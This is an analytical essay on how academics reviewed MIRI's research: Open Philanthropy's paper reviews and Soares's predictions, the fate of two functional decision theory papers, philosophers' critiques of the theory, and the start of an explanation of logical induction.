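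The most damaging complaint was that the papers were poorly motivated. One reviewer of "Uniform Coherence", who worked on decisions under limited computing power, found the general problem very interesting but saw no reason why the paper's conditions were the right ones. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with *n*, and a user who stops it early cannot tell how close the answer is to the final one. The reviewer described MIRI's researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", but warned that this impression came partly from a quick look at two or three other papers. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. A reviewer of the paper on delays found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing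 power is scarce.

Complaints about missing related work varied more. One reviewer of "Uniform Coherence" wanted a comparison with E. Mark Gold's research on learning a language from examples, and the other thought the paper should have included a line of work on the complexity of proofs. One reviewer of the paper on delays listed nine earlier papers and theses, some of which the paper already cited, and said it wrongly described one of them as requiring bounded delays. The other reviewer knew of no previous work on unbounded delays and thought the problem so new that there was little to build on. This disagreement between two paid experts suggests that a missed reference doesn't prove the authors were isolated from academia.

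Both outside reviewers of the paper on delays thought the mathematics easy. One wrote that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer thought the existing proof had gaps that kept it from establishing the result, though considerable effort could probably repair them. An adviser found the proof more complicated than standard methods would require and wondered whether the authors knew the relevant literature well enough.

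Doubts about AI risk came from the advisers. The adviser who reviewed "Uniform Coherence" said that its guarantees concern what a system will do given enough time to think, whereas safety depends on what a real system does with limited time. A system could satisfy the conditions and still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake later. This adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

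None of the reviewers objected to where the work appeared. They read papers, not forum posts, and two of the three papers were preprints in the ordinary academic format, so the exercise mainly tested the writing and subject matter. It can't show how many specialists would have found the papers without being paid, or how the same people would have reacted to a LessWrong post. But it counts against the idea that getting the theory to academics in a PDF would have been enough.

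The reviewers could follow the papers but couldn't see why the results mattered, so poor prose was not the main problem. Their summaries of the results were detailed and mostly sympathetic. The adviser who reviewed "Uniform Coherence" thought it significantly better written than the average conference submission, and one of the outside reviewers also called it clear.

The same adviser noticed that "Uniform Coherence" did not mention safety. According to a post on MIRI's website, the interesting point was that this paper and the one on delays described two kinds of good reasoning that were hard to combine. An academic who read only one of the papers would have missed this. Including this explanation in the papers might have helped more than any change of venue.

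### Soares's predictions

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares gave odds that an outside reviewer would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad / meh / good (percent) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniform Coherence" | 20 / 60 / 20 | Neither reviewer was much impressed, though both thought the argument sound |
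| Paper on unbounded delays | 35 / 57 / 8 | Both reviewers thought the results easy and of little significance, and one found gaps in the proof |
| Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors" | 40 / 35 / 25 | Very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25 / 65 / 10 | The reviewer was impressed |

A rough calculation shows how good the forecast was. The reviewers did not use these labels, but it seems fair to count both reviews of "Uniform Coherence" as meh, both reviews of the paper on delays as bad, and the review of the theorem-proving paper as good. If the reviews were independent, Soares's odds gave this outcome a probability of

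0.60 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0044.

Guessing, with a one-third chance for each label, would have given the five actual labels a probability of (1/3)^5, or about 0.0041. The forecast did barely better than that overall, but about 3.6 times better without the theorem-proving paper. Soares predicted the response to the two papers on logical uncertainty fairly well and badly underestimated how much a specialist would like the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Five reviews are too few to say much about his judgment, and changing one label could make the forecast look worse than guessing.

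His written predictions were more accurate than his numerical ones. He expected reviewers of "Uniform Coherence" to find it well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to be unsure what problem it solved. He predicted that reviewers would fault the paper on delays for ignoring obvious simplifications, and two did. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought that paper's result was incorrect, but one reviewer was unwilling to accept it as proved.

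Soares based his forecast for "Uniform Coherence" on reviews from IJCAI, a large AI conference, so MIRI had evidently submitted the paper there. As with *Functional Decision Theory*, the publication record lists only a preprint. The episode also suggests MIRI had a good idea of what academics would dislike about the paper.

MIRI had another reason for making predictions in advance. It told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence. Soares thought the work was progress and still gave an 80 percent chance that a reviewer of "Uniform Coherence" would be unimpressed. If we assume, for illustration, that the chance would have been 95 percent had the work been worthless, a lukewarm review multiplies the odds that it was worthless by only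 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A favorable review would multiply the odds that it was valuable by 0.20/0.05, or 4. Favorable reviews are stronger evidence than lukewarm ones whenever reviewers seldom like such papers. But because MIRI expected experts to be unimpressed even by its successes, it needed some other way to find out when it was failing.

### MIRI's replies

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He called one of the harshest reviews of the paper on delays "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He admitted that the paper's notation was needlessly strange because its authors came from outside the subfield. He also conceded that the proof was lax, and Taylor published clarifications that Soares believed filled the gaps.

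Soares rejected other criticisms because he thought the reviewers had judged the papers against the wrong goal. One reviewer had asked why the paper did not use a standard method that averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example constructed to defeat this method. He was also untroubled by the long running times, because he compared the algorithm with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. By that standard, an algorithm that needed doubly exponential time but eventually finished was progress. This answers the objection if the aim is to define ideal reasoning, but it does little for a computer scientist who wants to know how a reasoner with limited time should behave, which the reviewers had understood to be the question.

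Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was especially compelling alone. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between statements, and the one in the paper on delays learns statistical patterns, such as how often each digit of π occurs. The simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible, and attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. Soares had thought that someone of the caliber of Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, would be at least a little excited by the two papers together, but Open Philanthropy had reviewed them as separate results.

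Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had offered a more general defense before the reviews. In an email that Soares excerpted, he argued that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, which might take three paragraphs to explain and would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He regarded impressive proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. As an example of progress without a solution, he gave the realization that nobody knows how to make an AI system indifferent to whether people press its off switch.

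Important ideas often look simple afterward, and Yudkowsky cited the idea of a causal model as an example. But unimportant ideas often look simple too, so a reviewer's remark that a result is easy doesn't show whether it is important. The defense also fits the paper on delays poorly, because its reviewers complained that the proof was overcomplicated as well as that the result was easy.

The deepest disagreement was over what MIRI should work on. Soares wrote that the institute looked for questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected to find "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" there. Such questions often fit awkwardly in academia, which was part of the reason for having a nonprofit do the research. On this account, computer scientists responded coolly partly because of how MIRI chose its subjects, and publishing elsewhere would not have changed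 their response.

### The missing paper and the argument over publications

The five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed did not include the paper Soares thought academics would like most, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem". The paper is about agents that learn to predict one another, and a refereed conference on uncertainty in AI accepted it in 2016. Soares had listed it among MIRI's top five and gave it a more than 40 percent chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, well above his figure for any reviewed paper.

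Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, to see what an additional employee might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work on which its adviser Christiano might have collaborated. The grain of truth paper drew on a technique that Christiano had helped develop, which may have counted against it. Both criteria were sensible for a funder, but they make the five results a poor guide to how academics respond to MIRI's best work. Still, leaving out the grain of truth paper should not be given too much weight, because even Soares thought a "good" less likely than not, and a better review would not have settled the advisers' doubts about relevance to safety.

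The reviews soon became evidence in a public argument about MIRI's record. During its fundraiser that autumn, a critic pointed out that MIRI had published little for an organization spending about $2 million a year. The critic also doubted that a gap in background knowledge could explain the verdict, because Dewey had spent 100 hours on the program and both he and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. MIRI's staff answered that they did not want to recreate academia's pressure to publish, and that logical induction was useful research that could also attract academic collaborators. They also said that Open Philanthropy had misunderstood their warnings, and that Soares had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence of what MIRI had achieved, not just that outsiders would fail to appreciate them.

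The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would be no more favorable, and lost.

### The review that changed the funder's mind

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly sum of $1.25 million was two and a half times the rate of its first grant and close to the sum it had refused the year before. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, published by Open Philanthropy, attributes the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated the researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was similarly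 excited about MIRI's technical work.

MIRI announced the grant in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) and said that the funder had become more favorable toward its technical output. Open Philanthropy's view had improved, but on balance the advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of the research. It now thought there was much better support for the claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The staff also increased the grant because they had made several more grants for work on AI risk since 2016, so they worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

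The venue probably had little influence on the new review. Logical induction was a stronger result than the papers the earlier reviewers had seen, at least in MIRI's opinion, and it connected the two lines of work that had seemed pointless separately. The reviewer also already cared about AI safety, a reason for interest that the first outside reviewers may not have had. And the review reached the funder privately, through people who knew and trusted the reviewer. It shows that a respected machine learning researcher could read and admire the theory, but not that such researchers were starting to use it.

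Later grants depended even less on new outside evidence. In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years and said its view of the basic case for and against MIRI had changed little. It gave a further $7.7 million in 2020. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default. Its largest grants show that it could keep its main funder without a growing academic readership.

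## One decision theory in two philosophy papers

Soares co-wrote two papers that explain functional decision theory (FDT) to academic philosophers. One journal rejected the first, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published the second. Because both papers present the same theory to the same audience, comparing them is a better way to see how much presentation matters than counting citations. Schwarz, who refereed the rejected paper, published his reasons.

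### From LessWrong to a preprint

FDT grew out of two earlier proposals. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted "Towards a New Decision Theory" on LessWrong, which became the starting point for updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe, and ranks policies using the probabilities it held before observing anything. In 2010 MIRI itself published Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory". A timeless agent chooses as if it were fixing the result of an abstract computation, and therefore also the choice of anyone else who runs the same computation. Unlike an updateless agent, it updates its probabilities on what it has observed before it chooses.

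In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credited both proposals, along with a book by Gary Drescher and articles by the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. They preferred a version in which the agent chooses whole policies, as in Dai's proposal, but presented a simpler one because they thought the difference mattered only in some problems with several agents.

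Spohn's article had appeared in *Synthese* and Meacham's in *Philosophical Studies*, both established journals. Spohn argued that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem, which FDT also recommends. Philosophy journals had already published ideas close to FDT, so the subject matter alone is a poor explanation for the rejection.

### Newcomb's problem under three theories

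Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box. She has already made her prediction and left. The dollar amounts stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

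Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent asks what each choice would be evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent asks what each choice would bring about. Nothing she does now can change the contents of the opaque box, so she uses the same probability *p* that it is full for both options:

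one box: *p* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. But the predictor can reason this way too, so an agent who follows CDT nearly always finds the opaque box empty.

An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure had one output or another. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, a different output would go with a different prediction. The probability of a full box is then 0.99 if the procedure outputs "one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "both boxes":

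one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These are the same numbers as under EDT. (The preprint has $999,000 instead of $990,000, evidently a slip.) FDT and EDT differ when a correlation does not arise from anyone predicting the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT refrains if smoking would raise her estimate of her chance of cancer by more than 0.1 percentage points ($1,000 ÷ $1,000,000). An agent who follows FDT or CDT smokes, because the lesion does not depend on her decision.

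Yudkowsky had argued in 2010 that this difference was real, because even someone who follows CDT treats the two problems differently if she can plan ahead, although they look alike. She would accept a chance to bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes the forecast, but she would decline a chance to bind herself never to smoke, because it would not protect her from cancer.

FDT is harder to accept when the agent can see what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first after seeing both full. An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 even when the million is visible, whereas EDT and CDT both favor taking everything. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that this case has the same structure as Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. In that problem, a driver who is very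 good at detecting lies will rescue a stranded traveler only if the traveler will pay $1,000 afterward. Many people think the traveler should pay, even though the rescue is already over.

Their blackmail example works the same way. A blackmailer threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, but she makes the threat only when she predicts that the victim will pay. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. A victim who follows FDT therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat. Paying becomes the better policy when the error rate passes 0.1 percent. The preprint gives 0.011 percent as a rate at which the victim should pay, probably a misprint for 0.11.

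### Schwarz's report

Schwarz, who works on decision theory himself, considered many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems" but had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writings on decision theory. The work had reached and interested him even though it was published on a forum.

He recommended that the journal allow a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors decided against it. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and that this paper met only the first standard. He also thought FDT was wrong, but didn't count that against publication because he rarely finds published arguments convincing.

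One of his main complaints was that Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. If a decision procedure is a fixed mathematical function that outputs "one box" for a given input, an output of "both boxes" for that input is mathematically impossible. FDT still requires the agent to work out what would follow if the function did output "both boxes". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible.

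Schwarz explained the difficulty by comparing it with how mathematicians reason from false suppositions. When they suppose that there is a largest prime, for example, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they could conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars, or a round square. Any rule that blocks these conclusions must specify which mathematical facts stay fixed. For example, it must specify whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can still assume that it gives its actual answer to another. If she can't, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

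Yudkowsky and Soares called this gap, the lack of a satisfactory account, FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may be false. In their formal version, they assumed that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her procedure's output. This is enough to calculate an answer in Newcomb's problem, but it leaves open how to find the right graph in a less familiar case.

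The second dispute was over whether FDT agents do better. Schwarz pointed out that this depends on how one measures success. Someone who already faces blackmail and can avoid ruin by paying $1 does much better if she pays, but someone whose known refusal deters blackmailers may do better over a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. But a causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz saw no neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that they could not yet give a precise definition.

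Schwarz also objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about a representation theorem. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, which gives a decision theory support beyond intuitions about cases. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT because Joyce left open how agents should imagine the results of their choices. Schwarz doubted this for two reasons. Joyce assumed that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes that she performs an act, and supposing a mathematical falsehood probably makes them incoherent. Joyce also assumed that an act is certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. But on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, the agent will probably never be threatened, and so will never refuse.

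Schwarz's other complaints were about scholarship and clarity. The paper resembled Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the proposal in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, but mentioned neither. (The preprint does cite a later article by Gauthier.) It relied on one rather sketchy version of CDT and ignored most of the detailed ones. It also moved between two questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. On the first reading, FDT would be a special case of CDT with an unusual view of what would happen, and Schwarz wanted the paper to drop that reading.

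Schwarz denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders or had broken obscure academic rules. The main reason, he wrote, was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". He thought that a few more rounds of major revisions would probably have made it publishable, but added that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5 percent of submissions.

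The referee may be unaware of his bias, and he could only partly speak for the editors. But his complaints were specific enough for readers to check, and many would apply to a paper by a professor. Any one rejection is also weak evidence, because such a journal accepts so few papers that even one with three times the usual chance of acceptance would be rejected at least 85 percent of the time.

### The paper that a journal accepted

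MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus". Soares's co-author, Benjamin Levinstein, listed affiliations with Rutgers and the University of Illinois. Levinstein and Soares left their names and their references to MIRI's own work out of the manuscript they prepared for the journal, as journals usually require for anonymous review.

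They started with problems on which they expected philosophers to agree. In the main one, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted, perfectly, whether she will stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. She values her life at $1,000. If she expects to stay, CDT favors fleeing, and if she expects to flee, it favors staying. Suppose she believes with probability *q* that she will stay, and so that Death will be in Damascus. The two options have equal value under CDT when

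1,000 × (1 − *q*) = 1,000 × *q* − 1,

which gives *q* = 0.5005. Joyce's version of CDT permits either choice at this point, so the agent may pay a dollar to die in Aleppo. An agent who follows FDT reasons that Death will be wherever her procedure sends her, so she stays and saves the dollar.

Next, Levinstein and Soares borrowed a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Without the coin she will certainly die. With it she has an even chance of surviving, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Under the versions of CDT they discussed, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, so she declines the coin.

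Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on this same case, although most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory gets it wrong. Levinstein and Soares conceded that some other version of CDT might allow the agent to buy the coin. They therefore added a case in which every standard version gives the same answer. The agent can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or climb Mount Olympus, where she would enjoy a conversation with the gods after her death. Her payoffs, after the cost of the climb, are:

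| Agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities have higher payoffs than Olympus in every column, so a causal decision theorist must reject climbing Olympus. But Death always predicts correctly, so the agent can receive only 0 in either city or 500 on Olympus. FDT therefore recommends Olympus.

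The manuscript avoided much of the resistance Schwarz had expressed by leaving out the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker problem and the case of a blackmail victim who refuses to pay after a real threat. Levinstein and Soares discussed Newcomb's problem, but acknowledged that philosophers' intuitions about it are too divided to settle the matter. They also took up an objection to their own theory based on a problem of Joyce's, in which a brain lesion makes assassins both more willing to shoot a despot and more likely to miss. They argued that the usual description doesn't specify how the lesion affects the decision, so they filled in one set of details and calculated what an FDT agent should do.

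Against EDT they used a more elaborate blackmail problem instead of the smoking lesion. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000, or it has termites and she will refuse. Paying is good news about the house but changes nothing in it. If *t* is the probability of termites, which would cost $1,000,000, an FDT agent calculates:

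pay: −$1,001,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*) = −$1,000,000 × *t* − $1,000

refuse: −$1,000,000 × *t*

Refusing is better by $1,000. Levinstein and Soares said they chose the termite problem because defenders of EDT have a well-known reply to the smoking lesion that does not work here. Yudkowsky and Soares had also used it, but only after relying on the smoking lesion in their opening sections.

They met some of Schwarz's objections with better arguments and avoided others by claiming less. They did not solve the problem of supposing mathematical falsehoods. They wrote that no full theory existed, that FDT would remain underspecified without one, and that they would discuss only cases in which the dependence was clear. They made no claim about Joyce's representation theorem, and they claimed only that FDT does better in situations such as those with accurate predictors, not that it wins in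 all fair problems. They did little about the missing predecessors, since the manuscript cites Gauthier's article but neither his book nor Fisher.

The abstract printed in the journal is also milder, dropping the word "fatal" from the manuscript's claim that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples".

### How far the comparison goes

Both papers were circulating by 2017, before Schwarz published his report, so "Cheating Death in Damascus" did not begin as a response to it. The dates therefore don't support the idea that an academic co-author rewrote a rejected paper and got it published. Levinstein and Soares could also leave difficult questions to other papers. They referred readers elsewhere for the reasons FDT needs counterpossibles and for details of their favored version, while Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to present and defend the whole theory at once.

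The papers had different authors, aims and referees, and perhaps went to different journals. Nobody has published the referee reports on the accepted paper, and those referees may have raised the same complaints and then received a better revision. Luck may also have contributed. If the two papers had been equally good and each had a 5 percent chance of acceptance, one would still have had a 95 percent chance of rejection after the other was accepted.

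The pair counts against a simple version of the venue explanation, because both papers were submitted to academic journals. It fits the explanations based on writing and personal connections better but doesn't distinguish between them. Levinstein brought knowledge of the literature and may have brought useful contacts, and nothing on record shows which parts of the paper he wrote.

### MacAskill's critique and the replies

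Another academic, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, posted a longer response on LessWrong in 2019, before journal publication had drawn one. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) observed that many people in the rationalist community took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and that Schwarz's post was an exception to the academics' public silence. Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with both groups, had suggested that he write it. MacAskill warned that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was "not much of a decision theorist".

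His best-known objection is a case he called Bomb. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would choose the right one. The predictor left a note explaining this. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction.

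FDT recommends the left box. If the agent's procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb there. A policy of choosing left therefore has an expected cost of the value of her life divided by 10^24, while a policy of choosing right costs $100. Left is cheaper unless she values her life at more than $10^26. MacAskill replied that she can see the bomb. He argued that when an agent knows exactly what each option will give her, she should take the better one, and that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

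Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied below the post that FDT was an umbrella term for a family of theories and was partly vague on purpose. Updateless decision theory gave a more precise standard, by which the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. By that standard, choosing left in Bomb is correct. Demski added that a decision problem should always come with a way of putting agents into it, and that agents can be fairly tested only by how well they do across all the situations this process could produce. In Bomb, nearly everyone with a policy of choosing left finds a harmless box and keeps $100.

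MacAskill had already tried to refute this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone expects to prefer avocado, tastes both and discovers that she prefers hummus. He argued that the standard would still have her choose avocado, because it judges her choice by her earlier beliefs. Demski replies convincingly that the standard uses those beliefs to rank policies, and that "take whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "take avocado whatever happens". But his reply does not settle Bomb, where the dispute is whether an agent should judge a choice from her present position or from before she reached it. Schwarz had said much the same about blackmail, where he thought neither side could prove its view from neutral premises.

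MacAskill also argued that FDT does not recommend taking only one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Her prediction then does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted this result in a similar example, in which the predictor looks only at the agent's eye color. Their position is consistent, but it makes FDT less appealing to people who wanted to take one box simply because those who do so end up rich.

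A related objection is that if a simple physical cause, such as a lesion, gradually turns into a sophisticated predictor over a series of cases, at some point a tiny change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Heighn, a pseudonymous defender of FDT, replied in *The omnizoid heighn fdt debate 5* that an agent who only looks at the lesion has not examined the decision procedure, so the advice need not change just because someone makes a prediction. This answers MacAskill's first example, but for a gradual series FDT still needs either a cutoff or a way for dependence to come in degrees.

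MacAskill's deepest objection was that no fact determines which algorithm a physical object runs. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one would not. It could be computing the negative of each sum, or computing the same sums with the sign meaning "positive". We choose the interpretation, but under FDT that choice can determine whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and thus how many boxes the agent should take. Demski thought that such problems also affect other theories once the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own behavior. That may be true, but it doesn't tell an FDT agent which interpretation to use.

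MacAskill preferred to apply CDT separately to acts and to character. CDT can recommend becoming the sort of person who keeps promises and resists blackmail, because such a person may do better in life, but the individual act of refusing to pay a blackmailer can still be irrational. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had confused evaluating acts with evaluating character, for instance when they asked which theory parents would want their daughter to follow. The answer depends on the world she lives in, and parents would not want her to follow FDT in a world that burned people at the stake for doing so.

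Schwarz's critics had a similar disagreement with him. A commenter on his blog argued that FDT agents lose only in situations that are impossible if predictors are perfect and rare if they are merely good. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to compare how agents do in each decision problem, however they came to face it, and admitted that he could not prove this test was better.

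Schwarz's most original counterexample was about having children. A man knows that a child would make his life miserable, and that his father followed FDT when he faced the same choice. Under FDT he should have the child, since otherwise he would probably never have been born. An agent who follows CDT stays childless and is happier. Defenders of FDT reply that the comparison is unequal, because only the man who follows FDT shares a decision theory with his father. If every agent follows the same theory as his father, most CDT agents are never born. This reply is reasonable if the question is which theory would serve a whole family best, but Schwarz was asking what a man who already exists should do.

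### Philosophers' responses since 2020

In a later blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz grouped FDT with the theories of Fisher and Meacham and offered a case he called Newcomb's Revenge. In this case, the opaque box contains a million dollars only if the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people disposed to take one box in the original receive $1,000 and the others receive $1,001,000. Schwarz considered the new problem no less fair than the original. A commenter objected that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, as the original predictor does, and rarely punish them for it. Schwarz answered that real people also care about others and about their own integrity, so CDT may already advise them to cooperate.

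The most constructive academic response came from Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, who supports CDT. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), a conference paper from the Amsterdam Colloquium, he tried to repair the part of FDT that Schwarz had found most obscure. He first argued that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. "If the winner had been Norwegian" can mean that someone else won. In the same way, "if my decision procedure had recommended one box" can mean that I had a different procedure, which is possible. An agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood only if it is certain which function it runs and certain that it would still run that function if the output were different. Humans are rarely in that position, but an AI system that can read its own source code might be.

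Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and rejected it. They argued that the predictor forecasts the procedure the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that procedure behaving differently. Kocurek's version avoids this problem if the agent does not know which procedure she uses and the predictor tracks whichever one that is. He thought it gave the answers that supporters of FDT want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

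Kocurek argued that the problem was still solvable for agents that do know their own code. Philosophers already have several theories of counterpossibles, some using impossible worlds and others using causal graphs that include mathematical facts. He answered Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities by separating the theorist's language from the agent's. An agent who entertains the contradiction "A and not-A" can give it probability 1 in her own imagined sense of "not". In the theorist's ordinary sense of "not", A and its negation still can't both be true, and the usual laws of probability hold. Kocurek acknowledged that this was not a complete theory, because an agent can reinterpret her words in a vast number of ways and must choose among them.

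Kocurek cited the rejected preprint, the journal article, Schwarz's blog post and MacAskill's LessWrong post, so an academic philosopher could find and use work from all four places. He treated the preprint as a main statement of the theory despite its lack of peer review. MacAskill had also made the preprint his main target, although he had read a version of "Cheating Death in Damascus". However, other people prompted Schwarz and MacAskill to engage with the theory. An editor sent Schwarz the preprint's journal version, and Shulman asked MacAskill to write his post.

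Outsiders who criticize or repair a theory are engaging with it, but that doesn't mean they accept it. Omnizoid, a pseudonymous critic of FDT, wrote in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that he did not know "a single academic decision theorist who accepts FDT". He was arguing against the theory and had not done a survey, but Schwarz, MacAskill and Kocurek all rejected it too. The argument has continued on the forums, where nearly 40 posts and comments link to MacAskill's critique, the latest from July 2026.

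## Frameworks that entered mathematics and computer science

Logical induction, reflective oracles and cooperation by proof came from the same circle as functional decision theory, but computer scientists have built on all three. Each answers a question that academics in some field had asked before MIRI did. Their use outside that circle varies a good deal, and much of it still involves somebody from the circle.

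### Logical induction

Soares announced logical induction in *New paper*, a 2016 post on MIRI's website. The framework grew out of Garrabrant's attempt to reconcile the two kinds of reasoning in MIRI's earlier papers, and some of the early work appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner who gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.7 must buy and sell shares in it at 70 cents. Every day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner announces new prices, and traders respond. A trader is a computer program that issues a trading strategy for each day. Its possible gains and losses are those it would have under any assignment of true or false to statements that agrees with what the prover has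 shown so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

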